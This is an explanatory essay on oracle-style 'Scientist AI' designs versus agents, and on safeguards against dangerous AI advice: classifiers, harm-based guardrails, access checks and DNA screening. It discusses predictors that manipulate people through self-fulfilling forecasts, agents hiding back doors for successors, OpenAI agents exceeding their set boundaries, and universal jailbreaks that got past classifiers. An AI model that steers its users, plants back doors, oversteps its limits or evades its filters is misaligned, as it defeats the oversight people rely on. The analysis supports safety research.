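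LawZero wants to avoid this by labelling the training data. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of computer programs go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source made a claim, and the Predictor has to work out how likely the claim is to be true. More flat-Earth posts would then teach it about the people who write them, and very little about the Earth. The ideal answer is

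P(y | x, D)

which is the probability of the statement y, given the context x and the whole data set D. For any sensible question, the data and the starting assumptions fix a single value, so the Predictor can't choose among equally correct answers to get the effect it prefers.

A predictor could still learn to steer people if its training rewarded it for what happened after they read its answers. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does. LawZero therefore requires "consequence invariance", meaning that no part of the Predictor's training may depend on the effects of its answers. This rules out even keeping the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, since that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The counterfactual oracle was also meant to prevent steering, but it earned its reward from answers that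 nobody read, while the Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to published predictions. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many goals but not all. The paper requires the symmetry only of the training process, because an imperfect predictor will probably not have it exactly.

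### The safety argument and its limits

Training starts from a random network, and Bengio and colleagues want to show that it is very unlikely to end with a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too risky. They consider only harms that take many wrong answers that all serve the same end, such as persuading a series of operators to switch off monitoring. Among random networks that fit the data about equally well, very few should make exactly the right mistakes. Since the training never rewards consequences, it has no reason to seek those few out. The result is

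probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous networks among random ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so everything depends on C and R, and nobody can calculate either of them directly. In one example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before serious harm results. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, R is

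0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

But if a single blind spot produced all 10,000 mistakes, R would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues point out that their theorem does not assume independence, but without independence the example gives no reason to think R is so small. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

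The argument also assumes that training ignores consequences and that nobody has slanted the data or the starting assumptions. It further assumes that perfect predictions would be safe to release, which is not obvious, because many harmless answers can add up to a dangerous one. Even the best possible Predictor is also limited by its data. If the data contained no clue that a fusion generator could become a bomb, the Predictor would miss that danger.

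Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude people who deliberately use honest predictions to do harm, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A successful Scientist AI could therefore still give honest advice that helps somebody cause a catastrophe. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. A poisoner could use that number to choose between methods. LawZero's design would withhold the answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to the system would have to be restricted and regulated.

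LawZero also wants people to act on the predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed using Scientist AI to check the actions of AI agents, to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress" and to help people build even more capable AI. In science, it would suggest experiments that distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a positive result a 90 per cent chance while the other gives it 10 per cent. After one positive result, the first theory is 90 per cent likely. If both theories had given that result the same chance, they would still be equally likely.

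Bengio and colleagues wanted help with superintelligence because people might need a safe superintelligent agent to protect them from a dangerous one, which hostile actors could create by converting a non-agentic AI into an agent. An untrustworthy agent might hide back doors in the code it proposed for its successor, so the researchers preferred advice from a system with no stake in the result. This is sensible if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, but it means that LawZero's plans for a non-agentic AI include using it to help create an agent.

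Nobody has yet tested the design at scale. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the data labelling but does not give a finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The Predictor has no goal and no memory of earlier queries, but a short program can supply both. Suppose the manager of the refrigerated warehouse writes a program that lists 50 possible settings for the next hour. For each setting, the program queries the Predictor for the probability that the food will stay cold enough and the bill will stay under a certain limit. The program applies the setting with the highest probability, records what happens and includes the record in its next set of queries.

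The Predictor has only estimated probabilities. The goal is in the line of code that picks the highest one, and the memory is in the record. The Predictor, that line, the record and the connection to the refrigeration controls together make an agent. Anyone who can edit the line can give the agent a different goal without retraining the Predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent, which they wanted to avoid when using it purely as a predictor.

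Language models are even easier to convert into agents, because they can also suggest the possible actions. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a model trained only to predict human text often acts like an agent if its prompt sets a goal, because the people it imitates have goals. An honest adviser might even recommend the conversion. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks an AI for the best plan within their resources, the AI is one of those resources, and often the most useful. The AI might truthfully tell the warehouse manager that the cheapest way to run her refrigeration is to connect it to the controls.

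### The pressure to let AI act

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools for two reasons, one economic and one to do with intelligence. The economic argument is the older one. If two rival companies have equally good AI, but one waits for its managers to approve every decision, the other will react first. Suppose the AI takes a time t to reach a decision and a person takes a time h to approve it. Removing the person makes decisions

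1 + h/t

times faster. If both take an hour, decisions come twice as fast without the person. If a better AI needs only a minute, they come 61 times as fast, so the temptation to remove people grows as AI improves.

People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during games. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose between the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, and every game has a clear result. An AI that advises a hospital or a government gets much slower and less certain feedback, so human judgement may remain useful there for longer.

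Gwern also pointed out that people usually want the result, not the advice. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was Google Maps, but drivers use it to get somewhere and would often be happier not to drive at all. Even though it only gives directions, it changes traffic when enough drivers follow them, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have complained that it makes traffic worse.

The argument about intelligence is that systems learn better if they can choose what to do. They can collect the most informative data, spend more computation on hard problems and look things up. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse than an advice-only AI. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Many of Gwern's examples, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, happen entirely inside the computer. An advice-only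 AI can do all of these, because they affect nobody until a person uses the answer. But it can't try something in the outside world and learn from the result.

Gwern accepted that laws and fear of disasters might slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some places, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Byrnes's case for oracles

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* replied that the problem of competition was a reason to choose oracles. Byrnes assumed that researchers could make an oracle that always answered honestly and did not manipulate people. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but its arguments are still among the clearest for choosing oracles.

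Byrnes argued that if an oracle is not capable enough, people can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. This is a good answer to Gwern's claim about intelligence, because a series of oracles could become very capable without ever acting. It doesn't address the economic argument, because using each new oracle would still involve waiting for people to act. It also makes the restriction less reassuring, because an oracle that can explain how to build a safe agent can probably explain how to build an unsafe one.

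Byrnes thought that rivals would need some agreement whatever kind of AI people built. A cautious agent will always be less effective than a reckless one at certain tasks, so somebody will always be tempted to remove the caution. Since people have to stop somewhere, he proposed stopping at oracles, which could already provide most of the benefits. He suggested a simple rule that a general-purpose AI could do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen", which outside auditors would have at least a chance of checking. A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much harder to write and enforce. He didn't want to ban narrow robots and automated systems, though he admitted he didn't know exactly where to draw that line.

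Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, quoted in the comments, describes how a company could get round such a rule by upgrading its AI a little at a time and insisting at every stage that the system was still narrow. People might also remain "technically in the loop" but have little influence, like the warehouse manager who stopped reading the proposals she approved.

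Every company with a capable model would also have to keep the rule. If there were ten, and each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it in any given year, the chance that all ten kept it would be

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

in the first year, and about 12 per cent over two years. These invented figures treat the companies as independent. In practice, one company that broke the rule would put pressure on the others, while a law that applied to all of them could make each much more likely to comply.

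Byrnes also argued that a rogue employee could easily change an agent so that it stopped asking for permission, but would have more trouble turning an oracle into an agent. He thought this barrier was probably not very high and might not exist at all. With current language models it is low, because programmers write scaffolding all the time. It would be higher for a model that people could use only on a closed system, where staff had to type in every question.

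A restriction that lasts only a few years could still give people time to prepare. But *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI systems that plan well but cannot act could make progress faster once agents arrive. The first agents could use excellent planners from the start, and people would have had little practice controlling weaker agents. The post therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing it down on planners. That would mean accepting the dangers of agents now to avoid a sudden change later, which makes sense only if the restriction is very likely to fail.

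### The market in 2026

So far, events have fit Gwern's economic prediction better than Byrnes's hope of stopping at oracles. Leading companies sell agents and use them for their own research. *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that agents make business sense and users want them. In law, *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* (Dickason and Bleich, 2026) contrasts a first wave of AI that drafted, summarised and brainstormed with a new one that produces finished, citable work. Dickason works for LexisNexis, which sells legal software, and Bleich is Anthropic's general counsel, so they are describing what their companies hope to sell rather than a demonstrated need among lawyers.

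Their example also shows that companies can meet some of the demand for agents under an advice-only restriction. A finished contract has no effect until a lawyer reads it and a client signs it. The AI may have searched databases and revised its own drafts, but that is much less dangerous than letting it send the contract or move money. Companies could therefore keep a person in charge of the steps with serious consequences, even where customers insist on finished work. This narrower restriction is more likely to last, but it requires people to decide correctly which steps are serious. It also requires the AI to stay within the boundaries set for it, which OpenAI's agents did not do in July.

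LawZero is also moving towards agents, and its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". LawZero plans to keep the Predictor free of goals and put any goals in separate code that people can read and audit, with the Predictor checking each action. That could be much safer than an agent whose goals are hidden inside a neural network. But the safety argument does not cover agents built on the Predictor, so LawZero would need a new one for the code that chooses the actions.

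## What safeguards can limit dangerous advice?

Developers and governments can try to limit dangerous advice by checking each answer, restricting who may ask, or changing what the model knows. They can also limit what people do with the advice by controlling the materials needed to carry out a plan.

### Filters on answers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users often get around refusals. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

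*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 per cent in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that people invited to break the system found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that needs less computing power and evaluates each answer together with the question. A simple check screens every conversation using signals from inside the model as it writes, and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a method that got all eight test questions answered in as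 much detail as an unprotected model would give.

This is good evidence that the filters make misuse much harder, although Anthropic tested its own product. Experts outside the company's contest found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Evading a filter can also make the answers worse. Two methods that worked against the first version cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. But somebody who lacks one piece of knowledge needs only one good answer, not a universal jailbreak, and a system can pass this test while occasionally giving such an answer.

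If people hold ten million conversations a day with a model, a filter that flags 0.05 per cent of them will flag 5,000 a day, compared with about 38,000 at the old rate. Nearly all of the people flagged will be harmless, and the filter will affect biologists most. If one conversation in 1,000 is about pathogens and half of the flags are on those conversations, the filter blocks a quarter of all conversations about pathogens, even though the average user hardly notices it.

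A filter trained to spot weapons would also probably miss the garage fusion generator.

### A limit on predicted harm

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that would judge an answer by its likely consequences instead of its topic. Their Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, would calculate the chance of a specified harm H if the system gives the answer, and again if it gives none. The rule compares the two as log-odds. For a probability p,

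log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the system withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if it answers) − log-odds(H if it does not) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose in advance.

Suppose the chance of a man-made epidemic is 1 in 1,000 without the AI's answer and 1.1 in 1,000 with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.095, so a guardrail with α set at 0.05 would withhold the answer. It would also withhold the answer if the chance rose from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million, because for rare events the rule depends on the proportional increase. This makes the guardrail strict about remote catastrophes, which is probably right if the harm is terrible enough.

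Somebody has to decide what counts as H. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and do not resolve it. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. During an outbreak, a doctor may need an answer that would also help an attacker, and people could die if the system withholds it. The researchers accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Many small answers

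A limit on single answers does little to stop dangerous help that is spread over many answers. Suppose somebody asks 500 questions over a year, and each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a catastrophe. If the limit, α, is 0.05, every answer passes. But the increases add up to 5, which multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by e^5, or about 148. The table shows how the risk grows from a starting chance of 1 in 1,000. All these numbers are illustrative.

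| Answers given | Odds multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.10 per cent |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.16 per cent |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.27 per cent |
| 200 | 7.4 | 0.73 per cent |
| 500 | 148 | 13 per cent |

The effects of real answers would not simply add up. A second explanation of the same step adds almost nothing, while two halves of a method may be harmless apart and dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to consider past questions, which would help it notice the second half of a method. That would not help in the example, because the rule is based only on how much worse one more answer would make things, and that increase is still 0.01 after 499 answers.

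They therefore say designers must check the total risk separately, and suggest a risk budget. If the budget were 0.5, the questioner would have to stop after 50 answers, by which point the odds would have risen by about 65 per cent. They leave to future work how to set such a budget and when to reset it.

A budget for each project would work well against one person pursuing one harmful aim through one account. The provider would have to link conversations over months, which means storing them and knowing who its users are. A person could still spread the work across providers. Ten providers with a budget of 0.5 each would together allow the full 5, unless they shared their records. A team developing a vaccine might also use up its budget faster than an attacker because it asks more questions about the same pathogen, so a fair budget would have to give credit for the harm that an answer prevents.

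Monitoring individual projects would help least against a general acceleration of AI research. A thousand companies might each ask for help with a legitimate product, and none of the projects would be dangerous on its own. The danger would be that together they advanced AI before anyone had learned to control the results. A worldwide cap on such help would in effect limit the speed of research. Governments would have to make that decision, because a provider couldn't build it into a filter.

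### Telling people what they did not ask

A guardrail would have to detect that the fusion generator design could become a bomb before it could apply its rule. If it then withheld the design without explanation, the inventor would not learn of the danger and might get a similar design elsewhere. Warning him would often be better, even though he did not ask, which fits Wentworth's view that safety should not depend on users' questions.

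Warning an inventor that the generator could be used as a bomb would also inform any attacker who asked for the design. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends mainly on whether the design is already public. If it isn't, and 999 out of 1,000 people who ask for the generator would innocently publish it, a warning could prevent hundreds of publications, any one of which would give the bomb to everybody. The one attacker would learn something, but far fewer people would end up with the weapon. Once the plans are online, a warning can no longer prevent their release and mostly helps people who want a bomb.

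An AI adviser could reduce the harm by withholding details. For example, it could tell an inventor that his design has a serious military use and that he should talk to a named authority before showing it to anyone, without explaining how to convert the design to that use. The inventor would then have to take the warning on trust.

### Checking who is asking

Developers can avoid many of these compromises if they know who their users are. A provider can give the public a restricted model and vetted researchers a less restricted one, which also keeps filters from interrupting biologists' work. For example, Google DeepMind plans to give the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its most advanced Gemini models and specialised science models, according to the Hindustan Times.

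Testing how well such schemes keep dangerous people out is hard, because applicants do not reveal bad intentions. Checks on identity and employment should exclude most of the novices who worry developers, but they are much weaker against people with real credentials. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* mentions the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. He would have passed almost any identity or employment check. A state weapons programme could also apply through a respectable institute.

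Restricting advice to trusted users disadvantages people without institutional backing, such as independent researchers, students, and scientists in countries the provider does not trust. Some of them do work that nobody else does, including work on defences.

### Changing the model

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information in the first place, instead of hiding it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of a model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This did not noticeably harm its other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with further training, the model withstood far more of that training than models whose developers had tried to suppress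 the knowledge after it was learned.

A model trained without dangerous information could still use it if somebody included it in the question. A more capable model might also use ordinary biology to work out what was missing. Removing knowledge affects every user, so a vaccine researcher loses the same help as an attacker.

All the other controls on answers and users depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without filters, identity checks or a risk budget, and the developer cannot take the files back. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their models, which makes safeguards inside the model less useful there.

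A restriction on one provider works only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and measures general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But even a lag three times as long would be short compared with the time it takes to train hospital staff or pass a law.

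According to the Hindustan Times, the think tank RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, including restricted access and the screening of materials. If filters, identity checks and materials screening each independently stopped half of all attackers, one in eight would get past all three. An attacker using an unrestricted open-weight model would face only the screening, and would have a one in two chance of getting past it.

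### Controlling the physical step

Someone building a virus from its genome needs DNA as well as advice. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The checks apply regardless of which AI, if any, the customer consulted.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make this screening compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they warned that AI could "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. These executives therefore take the premise about the bottleneck seriously, at least for biology. They also have an interest in this solution because, as ChinaTalk points out, most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers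 rather than AI developers.

The White House introduced a partial safeguard on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA, which must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, except in limited offline use. Violators can lose access to federal funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027. If open-weight models still trail the best models by about three months, they may have overtaken today's best by then.

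NTI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a broader law, objects that the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes further criticisms from several scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but says that some of its terms are vague and that the minimum length leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it leaves out machines already in use and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford is unsure whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will get enough money to write and test the standards, as it is required to do.

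Congress could close the largest of these gaps. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A national law would not cover foreign suppliers, and about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but not for small firms that sell only at home.

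Screening causes some delays for honest customers and perhaps raises their prices. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier, writes that screening is costly, slows some orders and sometimes means turning business away. He wants it to be compulsory because a competitor that skips it may win the order. His company would gain from such a rule, but his account of the incentives is convincing.

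Nobody knows how many attacks the screening of DNA orders has prevented, so the evidence comes mostly from tests. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the screening software. The study tested the sequences only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The software companies had issued fixes before it was published. This suggests that screening can keep up if people look for gaps and fund the repairs.

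*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders, for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of success and a 72 per cent chance of attracting attention, whereas an attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen will succeed every time.

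Safeguards can also control the physical steps that other technologies depend on, and the oldest example is control of enriched uranium. For AI research, the nearest equivalent is computing hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A DNA supplier can recognise a dangerous sequence, but a chip supplier can't tell from the chip whether the buyer will train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Export controls can therefore slow a whole country's AI research, including its safety research, but can't target only the dangerous projects.

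### Uplift in company policies and law

Most of these safeguards are voluntary, but the policies behind them treat help to people as a danger in itself, so limiting a model to advice would not exempt Anthropic or OpenAI from their own rules. A model that only answers questions can cross Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help to people with basic training. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, used a similar test. A model counted as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats.

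California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A separate clause covers certain crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models must also assess the risk that their models make such weapons easier to obtain.

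The California law mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents. It does not specify which answers they should withhold. It also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. That exclusion makes sense for the smallpox genome but works poorly for Bostrom's attention hazards, where the danger comes from singling out the best of many published methods.

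Lawmakers give much less attention to advice that speeds up AI research. The California law does not include it among its catastrophic risks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had a threshold for it, which a model would reach if it helped the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable engineering assistant. Filters do not block this advice either, because AI companies sell help with programming and research to anyone who will pay, and rely on the same help themselves.
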